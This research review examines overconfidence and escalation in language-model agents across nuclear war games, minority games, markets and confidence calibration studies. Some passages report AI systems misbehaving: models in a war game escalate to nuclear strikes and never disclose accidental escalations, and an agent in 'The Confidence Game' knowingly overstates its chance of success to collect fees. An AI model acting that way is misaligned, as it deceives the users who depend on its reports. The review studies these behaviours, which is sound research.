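*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) came closer to measuring beliefs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. State Alpha had more nuclear weapons, and State Beta had a larger army.

In every turn, each model first assessed the situation, including its own judgement and its opponent's. It then forecast the opponent's move that turn and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. Both sides chose at the same time.

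The models picked from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number that the models couldn't see. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions was 0, and all-out conventional war was 100. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration was 125, a first tactical nuclear strike was 450, and an attack on the enemy's capital and cities was 1,000. The side with the higher number generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright.

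No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model chose was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95%. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes mere announcements. After a nuclear strike or a more severe action, the de-escalation rate was 18% according to Payne's main text and 14% according to the appendix.

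The scoring makes the refusal to concede less surprising. A side that conceded while its opponent held firm lost territory and got little in return except lighter military losses. The models saw the results of earlier turns, though not the scoring formula.

The 25% figure doesn't show that the models expected too much from their threats either. Payne gives no comparable rate for turns that followed ordinary actions, so we can't tell whether nuclear threats made opponents more or less likely to back down. The models forecast only the opponent's simultaneous move, not its response, so the forecasts don't show whether a model expected its threat to work.

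### Deadlines and accidents

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve ended after a stated number of turns, between 12 and 20, and the player with more territory at the end won. The results below exclude models' wins against copies of themselves.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
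|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won most of them. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that the alternative to using nuclear weapons was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited strike and won.

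GPT-5.2 could have made this choice without thinking it would probably win. If a side is certain to lose by holding back, and a failed nuclear attack is no worse than an ordinary defeat, attacking makes sense at any chance of success above zero. The worse a failed attack would be, the higher the chance of success needed to justify it, as with the penalties in the programming contracts. Payne didn't tell the models how to weigh these outcomes, so we can't infer from their attacks how likely they thought success was. Since GPT-5.2 won six of its eight deadline games against other models, even high confidence might have been justified.

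The scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. One briefing warned that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Another warned that defeat would end the nation's independence and said that all options had to be considered. Payne acknowledges that the tournament can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario.

Random accidents made some actions more severe than the models intended. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. The 46 accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent about one.

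The simulation reached strategic nuclear war, the top of the scale, three times. Two of these were accidents in which GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and several tactical strikes (725) in the other. In the other case, Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately. The LessWrong forum critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* examines how Payne designed and interpreted the accidents and how they shaped the headlines about the study.

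Accidents could only make actions more severe, and they became more likely as the assessed risk of miscalculation rose. That assessment was apparently the model's own rating from the forecasting step. If so, a model that rated its risk of misreading its opponent as high was three times as likely to have an accident as one that rated it as low.

### Did the models underestimate their opponents?

A model that underestimates its opponent's aggression will usually overestimate how much territory it will gain. Forecast errors are therefore indirect evidence of how a model judged its own prospects. In the table, a positive number means opponents were more aggressive than the model had forecast.

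| Model | Average error, all forecasts | Average error, only forecasts that were too low | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 | +172 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −55 | +179 | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | +43 | +135 | 11% |

The middle column, which Payne calls "optimism bias", is always positive because it leaves out every forecast that was too high. A model whose forecasts were 100 points too high half the time and 100 points too low the other half would have no overall bias but would score +100. Gemini has the highest figure in this column, although it overestimated its opponents' aggression on average.

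The first column tests for a general bias, and only GPT-5.2 shows the kind we would expect from an overconfident player. At least 22 of its 43 points come from the 11% of its forecasts that were at least 200 points too low. Accidents may also have contributed. They affected 46 of roughly 650 actions, and each could raise an action by 50 to 400 points. If Payne compared forecasts with the actions after accidents, this probably made the average opponent look about ten points more aggressive than any forecaster could have expected.

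However, including GPT-5.2's game against its own copy probably makes its bias look smaller. Neither side went above 125 in that game, so large underestimates were impossible, and its 40 turns supplied about 80 of GPT-5.2's 280 forecasts. If those 80 were unbiased, GPT-5.2 underestimated the other models by about 60 points on average.

However, this bias seems to have made GPT-5.2 less aggressive. In games without a deadline, it kept predicting restraint, showed restraint itself, and lost territory to opponents that escalated further. Gemini expected too much aggression and acted aggressively, and Payne suggests that its expectations may explain its behavior. If the models escalated because they expected their opponents to back down, we would see the opposite. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the tournament results give no general support to the idea that underestimating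 opponents caused the escalation.

Two sides can also escalate without making forecasting errors or believing they are winning. Suppose each correctly expects the other to go one step higher than last turn and decides to match it. Starting from a major conventional assault (80), both would use nuclear weapons seven turns later.

Mutual optimism may not explain why Claude's game against its own copy escalated. The two copies crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4, and one had won by turn 7, but they generally rated each other's threats as highly credible. Under mutual optimism, we would expect each copy to doubt the other's threats.

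### When the side in front misread restraint

Some individual games look much more like overconfidence. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points. Claude wrote that it was close to total victory and that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking", because GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat. It forecast that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration (250), but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities (850) and won outright.

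Gemini made a similar mistake on turn 19 of a 20-turn game. On the previous turn, GPT-5.2 had announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and would be deterred by Gemini's nuclear superiority, and predicted that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident escalated them to strategic nuclear war.

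In both games, GPT-5.2 had a realistic view of its own position and attacked a model that had misjudged its own. Overestimation may have left Claude and Gemini unprepared, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 escalated.

GPT-5.2's reputation explains much of the misreading. Over the whole tournament, its actions matched its announcements 75% of the time, fell short 15% of the time and went further 10% of the time. A forecaster that expected restraint based on past behaviour would usually have been right, but would have been wrong when a deadline changed that behaviour. Both sides knew about the deadline, so the mistake was to give it too little weight. A model could make that mistake without overrating itself. Payne also chose these games because they were dramatic, and most forecasts were much more accurate.

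### Claude's doubts and the missing comparison

While playing against a copy of itself, Claude once wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and that its "intellectual approach" might make it overconfident about managing nuclear dynamics. It then threatened strategic nuclear war on the same turn.

Payne interprets this as self-awareness that failed to produce restraint, but part of it may have been role-playing. The briefing for State Alpha's president describes a Harvard-educated leader with an intellectual approach to strategy, so Claude could have been reflecting on its character's weaknesses. Claude also described its territorial position as critical, so, like GPT-5.2 at a deadline, it could have recognised the danger and still thought that holding back was worse.

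On every turn, the models also rated their own forecasting ability. Payne presents these ratings as a way to compare self-knowledge with performance, but neither the main text nor the appendices report that comparison or show whether high-confidence forecasts were more accurate than low-confidence ones. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote "I am not overconfident about forecasting or reading intent", although it had the largest share of severe underestimates in the tournament. Quotations like this can't show how well the models' self-ratings matched their performance overall.

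Payne has put the full results online, so other researchers could make both comparisons. Even a perfect match would only show that the models' estimates of how well they could predict opponents were accurate. Every game had a winner, so asking both sides for their chance of winning would have allowed the same averaging test as in the debates.

### Characters, wording and objectives

The assigned characters may have affected far more than Claude's remark. State Beta's leader was unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, with an "intuitive with bravado" decision-making style. Gemini repeated that phrase when it described its own unpredictability as a deliberate tool. State Alpha's briefing also warned that Beta's leader was erratic and had a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. GPT-5.2 later described Gemini in almost the same words. Payne counted the description among the assessments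 that emerged from play, but GPT-5.2 attributed it to the opponent's leadership profile.

Payne replies that each model played both states and that the differences between models persisted. This is good evidence that the leaders' characters don't explain why Claude behaved differently from GPT-5.2. It doesn't show how much all three models would have escalated with calmer leaders, because no games included them. The scenarios also stressed what a leader would lose by backing down. In one, allies had said they would reconsider their security commitments if the leader did so.

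In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute the escalation to the models' training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. States also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. If this is right, a model could recommend a nuclear threat because such threats are common in the texts it was trained on, regardless of how it estimates its chances of success.

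A small experiment suggests that the objectives set by the game matter too. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The players initially set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. After Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, they avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. When League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

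Escalation followed a change in Red's goals. If confidence in victory had been driving it, we might have expected more escalation in the second game, where Red had more weapons and so should have had better prospects in a war. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and caution that they can't tell whether the goals or the freely written moves explain the difference from Payne's results. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model and scenario to test the two separately.

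Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that using a language model to judge the results of actions can also cause escalation, because the model's wording helps determine what happens in the game. In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote the daily summary of consequences that every country read. Payne used fixed rules to settle each turn, so a judging model's wording can't explain the escalation in that simulation.

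Newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested, but no later war game appears to have asked players to estimate their odds of winning. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published in December with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a test of how current models answer nuclear-policy questions. The answers can show whether a model favours escalation, but not whether it expects to win.

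## Crowding in minority games and markets

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced the El Farol bar problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In it, 100 people separately decide whether to go to the bar, and going is worthwhile only if at most 60 do. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go, and the crowd proves them wrong. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang developed the minority game from this problem. In their game, an odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win.

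Suppose 100 agents can each enter a market with 60 places. An entrant gains $1 if it gets a place and loses $4 if it doesn't, so entering makes sense only if its chance of a place is at least 80%. If all 100 enter, they are acting as if at least 80 of them will get places, but only 60 can. Together they lose $100. Overcrowding would be even worse in the bar, where it spoils the evening for everyone.

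An agent can arrive at 80% in two ways. It may expect all 100 to enter but think it is better than most of them, which is overplacement. Or it may think it is average but expect only 75 entrants, since 60 places among 75 entrants gives each an 80% chance. Agents that reason alike could easily make the second mistake, if each decides to enter without considering that the others will reason the same way.

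### Skill, chance and counting rivals

Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999) separates these mistakes by comparing random and skill-based rankings. People who expect too few rivals will enter too often under either ranking. People who overrate their own ability will enter more often only when skill matters. The participants did enter more often when skill mattered. They also forecast the number of entrants, which allowed a direct check for miscounting.

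One objection to reading the extra entry as overplacement is that the entrants still had positive expected profits. Another, from Grieco and Hogarth, is that people like uncertain bets on things they feel competent at, so they may enter a skill contest without overrating their chances. Their own experiment supported this. Later experiments by Don Moore and colleagues fit overplacement better, because they found excess entry when the test was easy but not when it was hard, the same pattern as in the trivia quizzes.

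### A stronger model in a minority game

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested whether a better model keeps its advantage when its rivals use it too. Eleven agents played a minority game for 100 rounds, gaining a point for each win and losing one for each loss. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the winning sides of the last three rounds and its own recent results, but didn't know which models its rivals used. The table gives average points per round over the last 50 rounds.

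| Agents using the stronger model | Stronger model's points | Weaker model's points | Stronger model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 | – |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – | – |

Eleven players flipping coins would average −0.25, so the weaker model did about as well as chance. A single agent using the stronger model did better, but its advantage has a standard error of 0.13 and could be luck. Six agents using the stronger model did much worse than the weaker agents, and eleven did much worse than coin-flippers.

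Chong and colleagues explain this with a simple model. The weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, each choosing it about 54% of the time. A stronger agent notices the lean and chooses the other side about 74% of the time. One stronger agent offsets about six weaker ones, so two stronger agents in a group of eleven are enough, on average, to make their preferred side the crowded one. Six stronger agents should have had an advantage of 0.36 if they had split between the sides as well as possible, but a disadvantage of 0.30 if they all kept following the same rule, which is close to the measured 0.33.

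The stronger agents' choices were also correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.25 in the mixed groups, while the weaker agents' choices were almost unrelated. This is good evidence that the crowding came from similar reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the stronger model was anticipating the other players' choices, because six agents sharing any rule would often form a majority, even if the rule ignored the other players. By a direct count, the stronger agents chose against the option the weaker agents favored only 54% of the time. The experiment was a small pilot, with one to three runs of each arrangement.

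Agents that reason alike may overestimate their chances because of it. An agent that follows a pattern without expecting others to follow it will probably expect to win more often than it does. Chong and colleagues didn't ask the agents for their odds, but this would be easy to test. At most five of the eleven agents can win a round, so their stated chances should average no more than about 45%. Even an agent that says 50% is too optimistic, because its own choice makes its side more crowded. Against ten agents choosing at random, it would win only 38% of the time.

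Chong and colleagues also tried to make the agents less alike by giving each a private random number to use as it wished. The correlation between stronger agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups with six, but hardly changed in groups with three. None of these groups gained a clear advantage, and the lone stronger agent lost the advantage it had. Few choices seemed to follow the number, so the experiment was a weak test of whether randomness helps.

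Copies of a model also have trouble choosing differently from each other in simpler games. Chong and colleagues cite an experiment with 16 models in which two copies earned a reward for giving different answers. They still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

### Overcrowded bars

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with one or two places. An agent gained a point for going when there was room or staying away when there wasn't, and otherwise lost one. With four agents and two places, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that decided by flipping a coin would have overloaded it in 31%.

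The agents were told to maximise their own points, so their beliefs should be judged against selfish play rather than coin-flipping. Against three coin-flippers, an agent that goes wins half the time, while an agent that stays away wins only if all three others go, which happens one time in eight. It therefore makes sense to go more often than a coin-flipper would. In the equilibrium where all four behave alike, each goes about 65% of the time, and they overload the resource in 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it about as often as we would expect from selfish players with accurate beliefs, and only the larger models went too often by this standard.

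Even that result is doubtful. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs with large and small models may have differed in other ways, including the personalities assigned to the agents. Their figures also seem to conflict. They place 19 of the 20 agents from the four-player runs with large models in a cluster of 42 agents that contributed to an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average. But if overloads happened in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent in those runs must have contributed in at least 54%. The two figures can't both be right if they describe the same runs.

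Assigned personalities had a large effect. With three agents and one place, agents told to be cautious overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, while agents told to be optimistic did so in 89%. The optimists' prompt included "You expect the bar won't be too crowded." This tells them to underestimate the number of rivals, so the result doesn't show that they overrated themselves.

The optimists' choices were also almost uncorrelated, but independent choices can still cause crowding. If there is room for only one agent, three independent agents that each go 80% of the time will exceed capacity in 90% of rounds. Correlation measures whether agents go in the same rounds, so it doesn't detect a shared tendency to go too often. Agents with a low correlation may therefore still reason alike and have the same inflated expectations in every round.

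Mori and Johnson had each agent give a confidence level from 0 to 1 with every decision, but their paper doesn't report these numbers. Comparing them with how often the agents won would help show whether the agents that kept going expected to succeed.

Agents may also accept crowding because they like company. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more were inside. The agents could move and talk to their neighbours, but had no assigned goal and earned no points. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the limit.

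The agents did respond to crowding. Those inside stayed where they were in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable but only 42.4% when it was crowded. However, their messages were enthusiastic about meeting others, and one praised the positive energy "despite the crowd". Takata and colleagues attribute the crowding to social preferences that the model learned from human writing. Without payoffs, we can't calculate the odds implied by the agents' choices, and an agent that enjoys a crowded bar can go there without misjudging its chances.

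### Traders who think alike

When agents reason alike, they can help a market as well as harm it. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for one share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. Replacing random traders with copies of a language model kept the price closer to the true value. But when all the agents read the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value with only language models trading as with only random traders.

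Ross and colleagues also gave seven models 64 trading situations and subtracted the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value. The remainders were more alike in more capable pairs of models, whether or not the same company had made both. Differences between traders cancel out in a large group only if they are unrelated, so averaging over any number of these models would remove only about half of the variation in a single model's remainder.

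The situations also varied in recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views, and the researchers left the models' responses to all of these in the remainder. Better models may therefore agree more because they all use this information sensibly, rather than because they share more errors. The seven models yield only 21 overlapping pairs. The false commentary shows that shared information can cause crowding, but not whether the agents overrated their own judgement, because nobody asked them how likely their trades were to make money.

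In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) asked agents to forecast prices, but not their own success. They ran markets with 14 models, usually with 20 copies of a single model in each market. A share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. They told the agents this value and redeemed any shares left at the end for 14. On average, prices still rose above 14 before falling back, as they often do in experiments with people.

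Agents that forecast higher returns were more likely to buy. Ouyang and Sui conclude that agents act on their forecasts more closely than human investors do. However, the human evidence comes from a separate 2021 study of real portfolios, where people face trading costs and may not pay attention. The agents also wrote their forecasts just before their orders in the same reply, which makes the two more likely to match, as in the programming contracts. The finding still suggests that inflated forecasts can quickly lead agents to crowd into the same trade.

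The bubbles seem to have come more from following trends than from overconfidence. Another language model scored the agents' written reasoning from 0 to 1 for various habits. When prices were above 14, the score for trend-following rose by about 0.18 and the score for planning to resell to a later buyer by about 0.2, while the overconfidence score barely changed. Prompts that encouraged trend-following raised what appears to be the average price from 16.96 to 22.28. Prompts that encouraged overconfidence raised it only to 17.88, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

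But plans to resell may contain overconfidence that the scoring missed. Even if all the agents correctly forecast that the price will rise next period, they can't all sell at the top, because every sale needs a buyer and somebody will hold each share when it is redeemed for 14. Asking each agent for its chance of selling above its purchase price would show whether the agents expected more profitable sales than were possible.

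Whether copies of the same model produced a bubble depended on the rule they shared, not on their similarity alone. Twenty copies of DeepSeek V3 kept the price almost exactly at 14. Copies of Llama 3.1 70B produced the largest bubble, but copies of the newer Llama 3.3 70B kept the price close to 14.

Agents can also crowd too little. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had language models run firms that chose how much to produce. Higher total production lowered the price for everyone. The firms generally produced less than the equilibrium amount, which kept prices and profits high. Against programs that played the equilibrium or responded optimally, the models produced competitive amounts, so poor calculation probably doesn't explain their restraint. These firms saw how total production affected prices and could gradually learn to hold back, while an agent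 choosing a side in a minority game gets no such benefit from restraint.

### An entry experiment for agents

No published study appears to have repeated Camerer and Lovallo's experiment with language models. A repeat would need both random and skill-based rankings. Before each decision, the experimenters would also need to ask each agent how many agents it expects to enter and how likely it would be to get a place if it entered. An agent that expects 75 entrants for 60 places and thinks itself average should say 80%. The table shows the results we would expect from each cause of excess entry.

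| Cause | Forecast of entrants | Own stated chance | Effect of ranking by skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrating oneself | Accurate | Higher than places divided by expected entrants | More entry |
| Miscounting rivals | Too low | Equal to places divided by expected entrants | No change |
| Enjoying the contest | Accurate | Equal to places divided by expected entrants | More entry if agents prefer tests of skill |

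If agents reason alike, their main error would be misjudging how many others will enter. Their forecasts might be right on average but too low in the rounds when many agents enter, because whatever persuades one agent to enter persuades the others too. To check this, researchers could give agents different information, or mix in different models, and see whether the excess entry shrinks. Using models from several companies might not be enough, since the capable models traded so similarly. The instructions should also say whether the rivals are AIs or people, since models in the guessing game chose differently against each.

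If agents overrate their chances, varying the difficulty of the skill test would help explain why. Agents that neglect their rivals' abilities should enter too often only when the test is easy, while agents that generally expect to succeed should also enter too often when it is hard.

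## Whether stated odds show what agents believe, and what inflates them

The clearest evidence that competing agents overestimate their chances comes from asking them, so it depends on whether their answers reflect what they believe. A debater that says it has a 75% chance of winning may be reporting an estimate that guides its choices, or it may be producing a number that sounds suitable. Some debaters' private reasoning didn't match their bets, which is one reason to check which it is.

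### Testing stated odds against decisions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions on four medical tasks. A model read a patient's details and gave the probability of a condition such as heart disease. In a separate conversation, it read the same details and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers knew which patients had the condition.

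If a model's stated probability reflects all the information it uses about a patient, its decision to diagnose should add no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 30% of each group have the disease, the decisions add no information, but if 45% of the diagnosed patients have it and only 15% of the others, the model used information that its stated odds left out. This test works however the model weighs missed diagnoses against false alarms. Giving more weight to missed diagnoses will lead it to diagnose more patients, but won't help it pick out the ones who are ill. The test also requires the model to diagnose more often as its stated probability rises.

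Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the stated odds lacked, though usually only a little for the stronger models. Knowing the decision as well as the odds reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. On the second part, choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations and in the wrong direction in one, and the other six were borderline.

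Stated odds are therefore an incomplete but useful guide to the beliefs these models act on. However, an agent that consistently exaggerates would pass both parts of the test. If a debater believed it had a 50% chance whenever it said 75%, and a 60% chance whenever it said 85%, its stated odds would contain the same information as its beliefs and rise and fall with them. Yamin and colleagues also acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

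They also checked whether the models' odds met the martingale condition when a model learned another fact about a patient. The models generally violated it by much more than a simple statistical predictor did. Debaters violate the same condition when their odds rise on both sides, so part of the debaters' error may be a general weakness in updating, though that alone wouldn't explain why their odds go up instead of down.

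Models' bets now match their stated odds better than they did when Pal and colleagues found models betting against their own confidence. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should accept a bet on it that pays 2:1, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found far fewer such failures in the most capable models. Weaker models sometimes seemed to have one underlying estimate but express it on a different numerical scale for each type of question.

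A model that states accurate odds can still make bad choices. When *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers, models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But the models failed to decline questions that were too risky given their stated confidence.

### Confidence as commitment

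A stated probability may partly measure how likely a model is to commit to its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC.

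Even if stated confidence were a sincere estimate, it would predict whether a model commits to its answer better than whether the answer is right. If a model commits whenever its confidence passes a cutoff, that confidence determines its choice, but an answer with a 70% chance of being right is still often wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that could be predicted from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. In four models that answered without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance (0.49).

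The models in Kumaran's study had no rivals, but a debater's instructions require it to defend one side. If its stated odds partly reflect its commitment to that side, both debaters could give high odds even if neither misjudged the speeches.

### How the question changes the answer

It is difficult to tell whether stated odds are too high by comparing them with a model's internal probabilities, because those probabilities can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open models on four sets of questions, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the probability that the model assigned to the words of the answer. This averaged 14.9% when the answer followed the bare question and 73.2% when it followed the longer prompt that had originally produced it. The models were underconfident in 18 of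 20 combinations of model and question set by the first measure, but overconfident in all 20 by the second.

Stated confidence was also sensitive to wording. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the standard form of a correct answer got 11 points more confidence than another correct form, while a correct answer got only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one.

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), adding short remarks to prompts also raised the confidence that three small models stated, whether the remarks were critical, approving or irrelevant. The remarks also weakened the connection between stated confidence and the models' internal probabilities. Telling the models to report those probabilities accurately made no significant difference. Debate prompts are full of such remarks, many from the rival, so the setting could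 raise confidence for reasons unrelated to the strength of either case.

Researchers can also ask models to stake something instead of stating a percentage. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, gave three models a million fictional coins each and had them bet on whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. Each bet was at even odds, with a stake of 1 to 100,000 coins. The models won 168 of the 170 bets of at least 40,000 coins, or about 99%, and 74% of the bets of up to 1,000 coins.

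The stakes clearly contained information, but larger bets were more accurate partly because of the design. Each bettor's 150 bets in a round couldn't total more than their balance, so the average first-round bet was at most about 6,700 coins. By the last round, the average balance had grown to 4.3 million coins, which allowed an average bet of about 29,000. Accuracy also rose over the rounds, from 75% to 87%, so large bets would have been more accurate than small ones even if the bettors had split their coins equally among the bets in each round.

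Many of the predictions were also easy, since four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly. A forecaster who always predicted each model's more common result would have been right 86% of the time. The betting models were right 81.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% when they predicted without stakes, a difference that could be due to chance. Todasco didn't ask for percentages, so the pilot can't show whether stakes are more informative than stated odds. It also measured confidence in other models' success, and a model might bet less sensibly on its own.

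### Exaggerating to get the job

An agent may know its chances and overstate them because it gains when others trust it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this with a user who can do a task herself or pay an agent to try it. The agent collects its fee whether or not it succeeds, but the user wants to hire it only for tasks it will probably complete.

Suppose the fee is $1 and the agent has a 15% chance of completing a hard task. If it admits this, it earns nothing now but keeps the user's trust and earns $1 on the next job. If it claims high confidence, it earns $1 now. Even if it would lose the next job by failing, it still has a 15% chance of earning that second $1, so bluffing earns $1.15 on average. An agent with an excellent reputation risks even less, because the user will forgive one failure.

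Arghal and colleagues prove that complete honesty is never an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so agents could bluff without penalty.

They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so a false report couldn't be an honest mistake. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of those it would probably complete. In 36 of the 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the agent's patience, no report could affect the agent's income, so some of the exaggeration could not have increased it.

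Where the theory predicts that the model will always bluff by overstating its chance of doing the job, it did so only about 72% of the time, probably because it underestimated how well bluffing would work. In situations where the user was certain to hire it after a confident report, the model put the chance at 68% on average.

In a second experiment, the model estimated its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. When asked directly, it was 82% confident on average and right 73% of the time. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. The difference between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9, so a user couldn't recover the lost information by subtracting a fixed amount from every report.

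Agents bidding for live coding tasks had a similar motive, because a higher stated chance of success improved a bid's score. The debaters had much less reason to exaggerate, since their bets earned them nothing. They also bet no higher in public than in private. Deliberate exaggeration may plausibly inflate the odds stated in markets, but it is a weak explanation for the inflated odds in debates unless models exaggerate out of habit.

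### Training that rewards confidence

The habit of sounding confident could come from training. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model gives confident wording higher scores, the language model learns to sound confident.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers. When two copies of an answer differed only in that score, reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was bad. Language models trained on human preferences also gave mostly high confidence scores, whereas the same models had given a wider range of scores before that training.

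Leng and colleagues then retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On school mathematics problems, a language model trained with this reward model had a calibration error 6.4 points lower than one trained with the ordinary reward model, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. The language models were small and are now old, but the result shows that this kind of overconfidence comes partly from what developers reward.

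More recent training relies heavily on problems with checkable answers. This removes the influence of people's preference for confident wording, but it can still produce overconfidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that models trained this way become far too confident in wrong answers. They also show that training for accuracy can conflict with training for calibration, and they reduce the problem by separating the two goals.

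Developers can also reward a model according to both its answer and its stated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that some of these schemes push models towards overconfidence and others towards underconfidence. This may help explain why some recent models underestimate their success on coding and visual tasks, though they could also do so because the tasks are easy.

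### Trusting one's own words

Models also rate an answer as more likely to be right when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer to a multiple-choice question in either the user's turn or the model's turn of a chat, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They did this for all four options, so most of the answers were wrong.

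On average, six open models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn rather than the user's, depending on how the researchers asked for their confidence. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 8 to 22 points. Flattery would have had the opposite effect, making the models rate the user's answers more highly.

Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. Models can therefore state confidence levels that can't all be right even when they aren't competing.

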